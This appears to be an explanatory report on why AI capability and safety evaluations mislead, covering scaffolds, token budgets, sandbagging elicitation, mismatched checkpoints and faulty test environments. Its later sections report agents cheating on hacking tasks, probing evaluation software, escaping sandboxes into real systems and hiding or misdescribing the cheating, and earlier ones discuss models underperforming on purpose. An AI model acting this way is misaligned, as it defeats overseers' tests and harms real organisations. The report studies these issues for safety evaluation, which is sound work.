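The largest gap is nearly 25 points, and R1's score rose by three quarters. These comparisons are looser than METR's, since the last one compares Epoch's own run with a figure DeepSeek reported. Brand and Denain point out that some scaffolds generate several solutions and pick the best, so part of the apparent gain from a better scaffold comes from a bigger budget.

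They also found that some models often could not call the tools Epoch supplied, which made the run fail, but they did not report how often this happened. Kirgis and colleagues, citing SWE-Bench Pro's makers and HAL, put tool-use errors at "upwards of 50%" of failed tasks. Neither that figure nor HAL's own count of failures that involved an obstacle measures how many failed runs would succeed with better tools, because that requires a rerun.

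According to the change log on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, task environments and token limits together in February 2026. Scores improved "significantly" on the rerun, but it did not isolate the cause. Epoch now displays only the results from after the upgrade. Comparisons between a model's earlier score there and a developer's own figure would have reflected differences in scaffolds as much as differences in models.

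### Machine resources

Anthropic ran the cleanest of these experiments after noticing that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor time for each task, which runs in a container, a sealed-off software environment. The software that manages containers lets users set a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that was going well. The leaderboard's provider was more lenient.

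Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, from the strict one (1x) to no limit at all:

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 1x to 3x | 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| From 3x to no limit | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |
| From 1x to no limit | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Raising the memory limit from 1x to 3x removed most of the crashes but recovered almost no passes, because most of the agents that crashed were not heading for a correct solution. Above 3x, errors fell by 1.6 points, which would explain less than half of the gain in passes even if every rescued run had passed. The extra memory also let agents try approaches that a tight limit rules out. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages and run out of memory before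 writing any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and fit within the limit.

An evaluator who judged the damage by counting crashes would therefore overestimate it at 1x, where the crashes have little effect on the results. The same evaluator would underestimate it at 3x, where there are few crashes but the limit still determines which approaches can work. Anthropic regards tight and generous limits as legitimate tests of different things, provided the evaluator reports which one it used.

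The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of any leaderboard gap below three points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method. For Terminal-Bench 4.0 they ran the tasks with generous limits, then chose limits that do not affect the final scores, which reduced timeouts and errors. An earlier update, Terminal-Bench (2026), changed 28 tasks. Scores rose most on tasks that agents had failed because of mismatched resources, unclear instructions or outside changes since release. No agent had solved some of those tasks before the fix, but at least one agent solved each of them afterwards.

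### Token budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short fragments of words, and most evaluations stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens. Until late 2025 this limit rarely mattered much, because agents got stuck long before they reached it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that this had changed. AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models far larger token budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

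Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of tokens $T$ added about the same number of points:

$$S(T) \approx a + b \log_2 T$$

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so the average gain is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. An evaluator who saw only the lower score would have no warning of the higher one, and AISI notes that a shift of this size could move a model across a threshold in a risk assessment.

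The token budget matters even more in long attacks. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Folkerts and colleagues as finding log-linear gains in such attacks over orders of magnitude of tokens. *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. An evaluator that stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete the attack.

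AISI attributes the larger effect of token caps on long tasks to the number of tokens those tasks need. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks, the minimum number of tokens any agent needed grew with the time a skilled person needs, following a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. If a task takes a person ten times as long, an agent therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's time horizon.

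For the strongest models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon at 80% reliability from about two hours to 14. The longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours in May 2026, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation and less reliable than the two-hour one, though the horizon clearly increased.

Budgets matter less elsewhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with one scaffold and very large budgets. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over the budget that published results typically use:

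| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Some of the gains are small because the usual budget is already large. AISI's summary of the same research reports a gain of about 25% on the two coding benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 1 million would miss much more performance than the table suggests. HealthBench scores, by contrast, had levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

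The two large gains should be discounted somewhat. The FrontierMath gain is based on 12 problems, with a spread of 11 points either way. In half of the runs, the harness gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The researchers also counted a problem as solved if any submission was correct. On most benchmarks, the solve rate fell when they counted only the first or last answer, which is closer to how people use a model. Feedback is more realistic in hacking, where an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

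Two other experiments found little or no benefit from more computation. METR raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that raising the setting for how long a model reasons before answering lowered accuracy in most of their runs. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that their token cap is too low or that it is high enough. They have to plot success against tokens and check whether the curve is still rising at the cap.

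### Experiments with a known hidden ability

All the comparisons so far are between measured scores, so the model's full ability remains unknown. If a new scaffold adds ten points, a better one might add ten more. Researchers avoid this problem by hiding an ability they know the model has.

The usual method is the password lock that METR's guidelines recommend, which hides the ability unless the prompt contains a password. *Reference-grafting*, a technique for undoing such locks, gives the field its bookkeeping: *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) calls accuracy with the password the topline, accuracy without it the suppressed level, and the difference the gap. The share of the gap that an elicitation method recovers is then

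$$R = \frac{\text{elicited} - \text{suppressed}}{\text{topline} - \text{suppressed}}$$

An $R$ of 1 means the method brought out all of the hidden ability, and an evaluator using a method with an $R$ of 0.2 would miss four fifths of it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project led by AISI, reports the most realistic test so far. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests, and a second team tried to bring out what the models could do. Prompting was unreliable. The second team tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, but one of the underperforming models, which imitated a weaker model, gained less from them than some honest models did. Unrelated prompts, including Bible verses, sometimes raised scores as much as sensible ones.

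The team trained each locked model repeatedly on a single record of a stronger model solving one task from the test, and kept the version that scored best. This recovered the full ability of both locked models. Training on tasks from a different test did not work when the model was hiding only one skill, and training the models not to refuse recovered none of the hidden ability.

The successful method, training, could err in the opposite direction and raise scores more than the password did. On a set of hacking challenges, one locked model scored 13 points better with its password but about 35 points better after training, an $R$ of roughly 2.7. The training must have taught the model something, or removed some other weakness, as well as undoing the lock. Honest models sometimes gained too, by ten points in two cases. An evaluator who wants to avoid understating a danger can accept this,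 because someone who stole the model could train it in the same way. But a gain from training is poor evidence that a model was hiding anything.

Other researchers change the model's internals instead. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues told four open models to answer badly and measured changes in the activity of their attention heads, small components that pass information between words. Heads that normally work in groups became less coordinated. Switching off the heads that had changed most recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off random ones, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) applied a similar approach to 48 locked versions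 of three small models.

These techniques rely on comparing a model answering honestly with the same model holding back. An evaluator with a new model has no guaranteed honest version to compare, so the results are hard to apply to real tests. Most of the experiments also use multiple-choice questions, not the long tasks that make up most tests of dangerous capabilities, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that a model has worked out for itself. The experiments do show that an evaluator can try many reasonable prompts, see little improvement, and still measure performance far below the model's true level.

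### Standard scaffold or best scaffold

Evaluators disagree about whether to test every model in the same set-up or each model in the one that suits it best. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, explains that CAIS runs all models in the same bare scaffold, which offers only a command line, "to ensure a fair comparison". Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had used the same scaffold for four or more of the models they studied on only two of their nine benchmarks, so most published comparisons mixed differences between models with differences between scaffolds.

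The case for a common standard rests on an assumption that is easy to write down. Suppose two models could reach $C_A$ and $C_B$ at their best, and the standard set-up costs them $g_A$ and $g_B$. The measured difference is

$$(C_A - g_A) - (C_B - g_B) = (C_A - C_B) - (g_A - g_B)$$

The losses cancel only if they are equal, and often they are not, because developers tune their models to particular scaffolds and a standard scaffold can break for one company's models. Kapoor and colleagues had to repair several scaffolds after OpenAI removed one setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini.

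In AISI's work on hacking, the assumption fails in a consistent direction. AISI deliberately keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold for its main trend, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what models can do. The cap keeps models comparable over time, and without it the strongest models pass nearly everything, so the suite can no longer distinguish between them. But newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the cap also hides some of the progress between models. Measured at 50 million tokens, the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper.

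Testing each model at its best makes the score depend on how hard the evaluators tried, and developers know their own models better than outsiders do. There is also no natural place to stop, since a scaffold can always make more attempts. Epoch AI avoids the choice on its *Terminal-Bench* page by listing each combination of model and agent separately, which is transparent but leaves readers to decide which row represents the model.

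Stating what the score is for mostly resolves the disagreement. A weak common scaffold is a legitimate way to compare two models under stated conditions, as long as the evaluator has some evidence that it handicaps them about equally. Using the same score to rule out a dangerous capability is an error, because a person who wants to misuse the model will not limit themselves to that scaffold. To test for a dangerous capability, the evaluator needs the strongest set-up it can manage, and even then the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

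Cost is a weaker reason for using small token budgets than it may seem. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs averaged about $10 each, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' data would cost roughly $3,600 per model, although long simulated attacks and newer models may cost more.

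## Documentary evidence: was the tested model the released one?

A rerun with a better scaffold or a larger budget measures only the checkpoint the evaluator was given, and the public often uses a different one. Developers report safety tests in a *system card* or *model card*, a document they publish with a model. In several well-documented cases, the scores in these documents came from a different version than the one released, though readers tend to assume they describe the model they can use.

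### Why the versions differ

Because testing can take weeks, developers hand over a checkpoint before they finish training and release a later one. Even small final changes may affect scores. After some tests of its o1 model, for example, OpenAI improved how well the model followed instructions and formats.

Developers then add software around the model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers a model that xAI serves with a system prompt (instructions placed before every conversation) and filters that block requests about subjects such as biological weapons. On MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model lies under pressure, Grok 4 Fast was dishonest 47% of the time, and a short instruction in the system prompt to be truthful cut this to 21%. xAI wrote in one passage that it had adopted such an instruction and in another that the deployed prompt did not contain one, so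 a reader can't be sure which figure describes the product.

Developers also change models that are already in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers several models behind a router, a program that picks one of them for each request. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models. The public name often stays the same through such changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found from DeepSeek's release notes that the name `deepseek-chat` covered ten documented releases in 19 months. They use the term *silent update* for a change in behaviour that a provider does not tie to a named version and date.

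### Deliberate differences

Sometimes a developer tests a different version on purpose. A *helpful-only* model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It rarely refuses, so evaluators are less likely to mistake a refusal for inability. Anthropic tested several helpful-only checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, several checkpoints with its usual safety training, and the final release candidate. xAI likewise removed Grok 4 Fast's safeguards before testing it on biology, chemistry and hacking.

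According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic reported some of Claude Opus 4.7's dangerous-capability scores as the highest that any of several checkpoints reached. Reporting the highest score slightly overstates the danger, even if the checkpoints are equally capable. For example, if five checkpoints each have a true pass rate of 50% on 40 tasks, with one attempt per task, chance alone moves each score by about eight points either way, and the highest of the five averages about 59%.

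Developers can make a similar choice about the reasoning effort used in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) rates the model High in cybersecurity based on tests at a very high reasoning effort, although OpenAI deploys it at a low one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests of an update to a later model. OpenAI ran the capability tests at maximum effort to find an upper bound and the safety tests at the lowest setting, which most users get. Each setting suits its question, and OpenAI states the settings so readers can tell which one applies to which results.

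A helpful-only test can still understate the risk if the developer makes the helpful-only version early and then keeps improving the model it will release. The test also provides no evidence about refusals, which the developer has to test on a version with safety training.

### o1 and the near-final checkpoint

When OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, its *o1 System Card* did not indicate that the scores came from more than one version of the model. It included only a general caution that the numbers for the model in production "may vary slightly". Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse than the older o1-preview on some of the tests. An OpenAI employee known as Roon explained that the company had run some of them on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well, and that the released model should be better. The blogger thezvi collected these exchanges in *The o1 System Card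 Is Not About o1* and wrote to OpenAI on 11 December to ask which results applied to the released model. Two days later, OpenAI had not given a substantive answer.

On 19 December OpenAI (2024) added a passage that named the two checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | What OpenAI tested on it |
|---|---|
| `o1-near-final-checkpoint` | External red teaming, in which outsiders try to make the model misbehave, and the dangerous-capability tests under the Preparedness Framework |
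| `o1-dec5-release` | Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations, and the safety of the model's written reasoning |

OpenAI had therefore tested the released model for good behaviour and an earlier version for danger. It judged that the earlier results still applied because both versions had the same base model and the later training was incremental. By then it had also launched an improved o1, on 17 December, and noted that the card did not cover that version.

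Better instruction following matters in agent tests because many failures there come from misusing a tool or a format. METR, an outside partner that tested o1, estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious. Thezvi assumed that METR had tested the final model, but the o1 system card reports METR's work alongside the external red teaming, so METR probably had the near-final checkpoint.

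It is less clear whether the mismatch affected the decision to release o1. OpenAI had rated the model medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Its rules allowed it to deploy any model rated medium or below with safeguards in place, so the decision would have changed only if the released version had rated high in some category. thezvi thought that o1 might deserve medium in more categories but would have been surprised by a high rating. The greater worry was that the same mistakes could hide a high rating in a future model.

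OpenAI was more open in the next case. The *o3-mini System Card* named the near-final and launched checkpoints from the start, and OpenAI used the near-final one only for red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants. In September 2025, however, xAI reported that it had run all its Grok 4 Fast tests on a "near-final release checkpoint", without explaining what changed afterwards or retesting the released model. Anthropic stated that it had evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of the scores it reported as the highest of several came from other versions.

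### Updates and addenda

A system card that is accurate at release can be out of date a month later. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and documented the change 24 days later in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI estimated that the update had cut poor responses by 65 to 80%. Until the addendum came out, the published results made the default model look worse than it was.

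Documentation has since become more detailed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, and one entry corrects medical-advice scores that came from a misconfigured test. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate addenda for later versions, such as an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026. However, one model name can still refer to two versions. In August 2026 OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while its coding product, Codex, kept the July version, and the two are distinguished in the card only by month.

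The same card makes it possible to follow one model, GPT-5.5 Instant, through two updates. The table gives the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's content policy on deliberately difficult prompts. It also includes the scores from the card that OpenAI published when it launched the model in May:

| Category | Launch version, May card | Launch version, August card | After May update, August card | After June update, August card |
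|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Hate | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 |

The three August columns are comparable, and they show that the updates mostly made the model safer. For example, the rate of bad responses to gore prompts fell from about 40% to 17%. The launch version's two columns are not comparable, although they appear to describe the same model. Its hate score rose by 17 points between the cards, and the older GPT-5.3 Instant's score also rose, from 0.904 to 1.000, which suggests that the test or its grader changed. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across cards for this reason. Anyone who does so to track a model's versions could mistake a change in the grading for a change in the model.

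Passing a test before an update is also weak evidence of how a model will behave afterwards. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a 2026 paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, argues from a proof and experiments that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably establish that it will stay aligned after an update. The result doesn't show how likely an ordinary update is to cause harm.

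### Testing until the model passes

Testing many checkpoints helps with the mismatch problem, since the developer can release the last one tested, but it creates another. Critics of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 objected that if a developer runs the same tests on successive checkpoints, uses the results to guide training, and releases a checkpoint once it passes, the released model is bound to pass. Passing is then much weaker evidence of good behaviour, because the model may have learned to behave well only in situations like the tests, or may recognise a test and hide what it would otherwise do.

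Selection weakens the evidence even if the developer never trains on the results. Suppose a flawed model has a chance $q$ of getting through the tests by luck, and the developer tries $n$ checkpoints that all have the flaw. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ is 10%, one checkpoint passes 10% of the time, but at least one of ten passes 65% of the time. Successive checkpoints of one model resemble each other, so their results are not independent and the real figure is probably below 65%.

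Anthropic researchers who had worked on the assessment disputed the description. They said that they had not trained the model against a fixed set of tests for deception and that their methods had changed as they went. One conceded that the same problem could still arise with testers, since a developer could keep going until its best testers stopped finding anything. Another said that when a test had influenced training, the team gave more weight to other tests, although it had not held any back until the end. The second researcher also argued that early checkpoints are themselves evidence, because a deceptive model would probably have been exposed at some point during training.

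The last argument is the strongest, but it depends on testers seeing the slips, and a model that learned to deceive late in training would leave few. The researchers also pointed out that they had not offered the alignment tests as proof of safety. Their case for releasing Opus 4 rested on its limited ability to cause a catastrophe.

One remedy is to keep some tests out of training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI drew half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. It also said which alignment tests it had built after training. Such a test cannot have shaped the model, though the developer could still use it to choose between versions.

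The objection applies mainly to tests of behaviour, which the developer wants the model to pass. In a test of dangerous capability, taking the highest score from many checkpoints makes the model look more dangerous.

### Can an outsider check?

Two 2026 reviews looked for a public record connecting the model in a safety report to the model that answers users. Such a record would be the AI equivalent of a *chain of custody*, which investigators use to show that a piece of evidence in court is the one collected at the scene.

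*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, also presented at ICML, covers seven providers that develop models and six that host them. To meet its full criterion, a provider had to name the exact version it tested, show users which version was answering them, and explain when a change in behaviour would lead to new tests or narrow its earlier safety claims. None of the 13 did all of this in its public documentation.

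The researchers also ran four small experiments, or probes, on live systems:

- whether a model steers a risky request towards something safer without refusing it outright
- whether DeepSeek V3 behaves differently depending on which service runs it
- whether one deployment behaves differently in different languages
- whether answers change over 30 days when the settings that add randomness are turned off

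Behaviour varied with the type of response, the service, the language and the date. The researchers caution that they could not determine what caused these differences. A service might run different model weights, a compressed copy, another system prompt or an extra filter, and outside testers cannot tell these apart. Differences between languages can arise even within a single unchanged model, which may refuse in English and comply in another language. The probes therefore do not show that any provider tested one model and served another.

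*The name is not the model*, a June 2026 post on LessWrong, reports a similar test of two services that offered a model under the same name. On one of them, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the prompt the tester had logged. No refusals on the other service cited such a rule. The tester could not tell whether the model had invented the rule or hidden software had inserted it.

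Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that sell access to their own models, and seven hosts. Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact version it tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 card, for example, reports scores for `gpt-5-thinking`, while the company's API offers dated versions such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the card does not connect the two. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that a response came from the tested version.

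The hosting company Replicate already has a partial solution. It identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that a deployment is identical to the one tested. Contracts are a further obstacle, because six of the nine developers have terms of service that ban benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that could cover it.

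Both reviews rely on public documents and probably cover many of the same companies, so they shouldn't be counted as two independent findings. In the second review, one person scored and a co-author checked the evidence. Developers may keep careful internal records that were not available for either review, but an outside reader usually has to trust that a published score belongs to the current model.

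### Did the released model score higher or lower?

In a few cases, evaluators scored both the prerelease and released versions of a model. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a score above 25% on FrontierMath, when most rival models scored around 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. The first figure came from a prerelease version with far more computing power, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI also used a newer release of the problems and probably a different set-up, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point gap came from the model itself.

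The ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, a set of visual puzzles, gives a larger gap and a clearer account of it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compares the two versions:

| Version of o3 | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | Lower computing power | 76% |
| Preview, December 2024 | Higher computing power | 88% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
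| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |

The 53% score counts seven unanswered puzzles out of 100 as failures, but solving all seven would have raised it only to 60%. At high effort the released model answered 37 of the 100 and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first were the easier ones. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that users would get less computing power than the preview had. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which may have raised the earlier scores.

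Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped even further on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by having people compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer. Meta submitted a version labelled "experimental", which came second, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version entered at 32nd. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the experimental model wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this model to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because the ranking measures what voters like, the fall from second to 32nd is weak evidence of how capable either version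 was.

The released model did worse in all three comparisons, but they are a poor sample. The companies chose to publicise these results, and they had good reason to use their most impressive version. That incentive is absent in dangerous-capability tests, where a high score is bad news, and a checkpoint from before the end of training is likely to be slightly weaker than the released model. The evidence suggests the same of o1, but it consists only of an employee's remarks and OpenAI's own description of the later training. OpenAI never published the released model's scores on the same tests.

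The best evidence on misbehaviour comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Researchers took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the final reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour to predict how often each would occur after release. They then counted them again in real use after release. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of roughly ten.

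The researchers then simulated a model already in use, so that the tested and released versions were the same. Much of the error remained, including most of the largest errors, because the simulated tools and software did not behave exactly like the real ones. An evaluator can therefore test the right checkpoint and still misjudge how often it will misbehave.

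## Reports from live safety tests: faulty environments and shortcuts

Even when the evaluator tests the right checkpoint, a score can mislead if the task environment is set up wrongly. In 2026 AISI and other evaluators disclosed several setup faults in tests of how well leading models can hack. Some made a task impossible, and others made it easier than intended. Agents often look for shortcuts, so a small mistake in an environment can change both what they do and what their score means.

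### How often agents tried to cheat

AISI's hacking tests include capture-the-flag challenges, each with rules about which systems the agent may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers five models' attempts at these challenges. AISI defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that would reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The label does not imply that a model meant to deceive anyone, and AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat.

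All five did so in some runs. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the shares:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Count, out of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
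| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

The Decoder gives the count only for GPT-5.4. The other counts are calculated from the percentages, all of which fit 475 runs per model. The total is 261 attempts in 2,375 runs, or 11%. The three OpenAI models are too close together to rank. The 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, since chance would explain about four points, although repeated runs of one task are not fully independent.

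AISI found these attempts with a language model that read every run log. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much the monitor missed by testing it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats the shares as lower bounds.

These percentages also count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. AISI says its staff read the logs behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, those results contain no undetected cheating. But it did not publish how many attempts worked, or scores with and without the cheating runs, so outsiders cannot tell how much the review changed any score. The detected attempts could have raised GPT-5.4's pass rate by at most 14.1 points, and only if every one had succeeded in a run that would otherwise have failed.

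AISI's assurance depends on how well its reviewers can recognise cheating. They have to judge from the actions in the log, because a model's own account is of little help. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40% of its cases. When AISI asked models afterwards what they had done, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed.

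### Answers left within reach

Some shortcuts exist because the evaluator left the answer where an agent could find it. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described several cases in a November 2025 account of cheating in agent evaluations.

The best-known case concerns SWE-bench Verified. A project's repository stores the history of its changes, and for some tasks that history included changes made after the version the agent started from. Users of the benchmark found that agents were searching this history and finding information about later versions of the code. As with a memorised fix, a pass obtained this way was graded correctly but was poor evidence of skill at repairing bugs.

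Scale AI found models using search tools to look up the answers to benchmark questions. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, including many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. In an earlier round of METR's tests, in January 2025, models also tried to raise their scores by exploiting loopholes in the tasks, and often succeeded.

Deleting the later history or blocking a website is easy once somebody knows about the leak. Old scores are harder to deal with, because a run from before the repair may or may not have used the leaked answer. Evaluators can check this if they kept the logs, but if they kept only the scores, they have to run the tests again.

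### A task with no solution

In one of AISI's hacking evaluations, staff had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model under test kept looking for a way to cheat and went outside the test environment to try to reach AISI's own evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

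An impossible task distorts scores in favour of models that cheat. In a suite of 100 tasks, one such task limits models that follow the rules to 99 points, while a model that cheats successfully can still score 100. The lost point understates ability, but this matters little on its own. A pass on the impossible task is more useful to an evaluator because it must be false.

According to NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic deliberately built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, so that any pass would reveal cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating across its five models, and suspects that training methods matter more. The results may differ because most of AISI's tasks had an honest solution, so stronger models had less need for shortcuts.

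AISI's broken task drew attention because the model did something alarming. If the model had given up, its run would have been logged as an ordinary failure, and nobody would have had much reason to check whether the task could be solved.

### Faults with effects outside the test

The same kind of mistake can affect people outside the evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents deliberately given internet access acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In some of those runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task look impossible within its rules. AISI found no resulting harm. That month, OpenAI also disclosed that two of its models had escaped a restricted test and broken into Hugging Face. Alspach (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that four services were compromised.

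In a third group of cases, a contractor was at fault. OpenAI reported that Irregular, a security company that tests its models, meant to isolate a set of capture-the-flag challenges from the internet but misconfigured the environment. One challenge had a fictional target whose name happened to match that of a real website. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes, the model mistook the real site for part of the simulation and broke into it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models reached the systems of three organisations during similar exercises, and that the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed.

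These intrusions also show how badly a score can misrepresent a run. The flag was in the simulated environment, so a model that broke into a real website would presumably not have found it, and the grader would have recorded a failure. Someone reading only the scores would have counted the run as evidence that the model could not hack, although it had broken into a working site.

After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that most testing could resume. By then it had tightened internet access, added monitoring of runs in progress and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It had also promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. The incident therefore kept AISI from running its most important hacking tests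 as usual for about two months, while new models were arriving quickly.

### The head start in Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI disclosed another fault, this time in its hardest test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built over five months. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can find and exploit a way through a network that security experts have reviewed and in which nobody has planted a weakness. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

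The agents had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. AISI intended them to start outside the network and first take over an outward-facing machine. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), citing AISI's technical paper, reports that a network misconfiguration let the agents reach protected internal services without this first step. They still had no login credentials.

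The effect on the measurement is easiest to see if the attack is split into its two stages:

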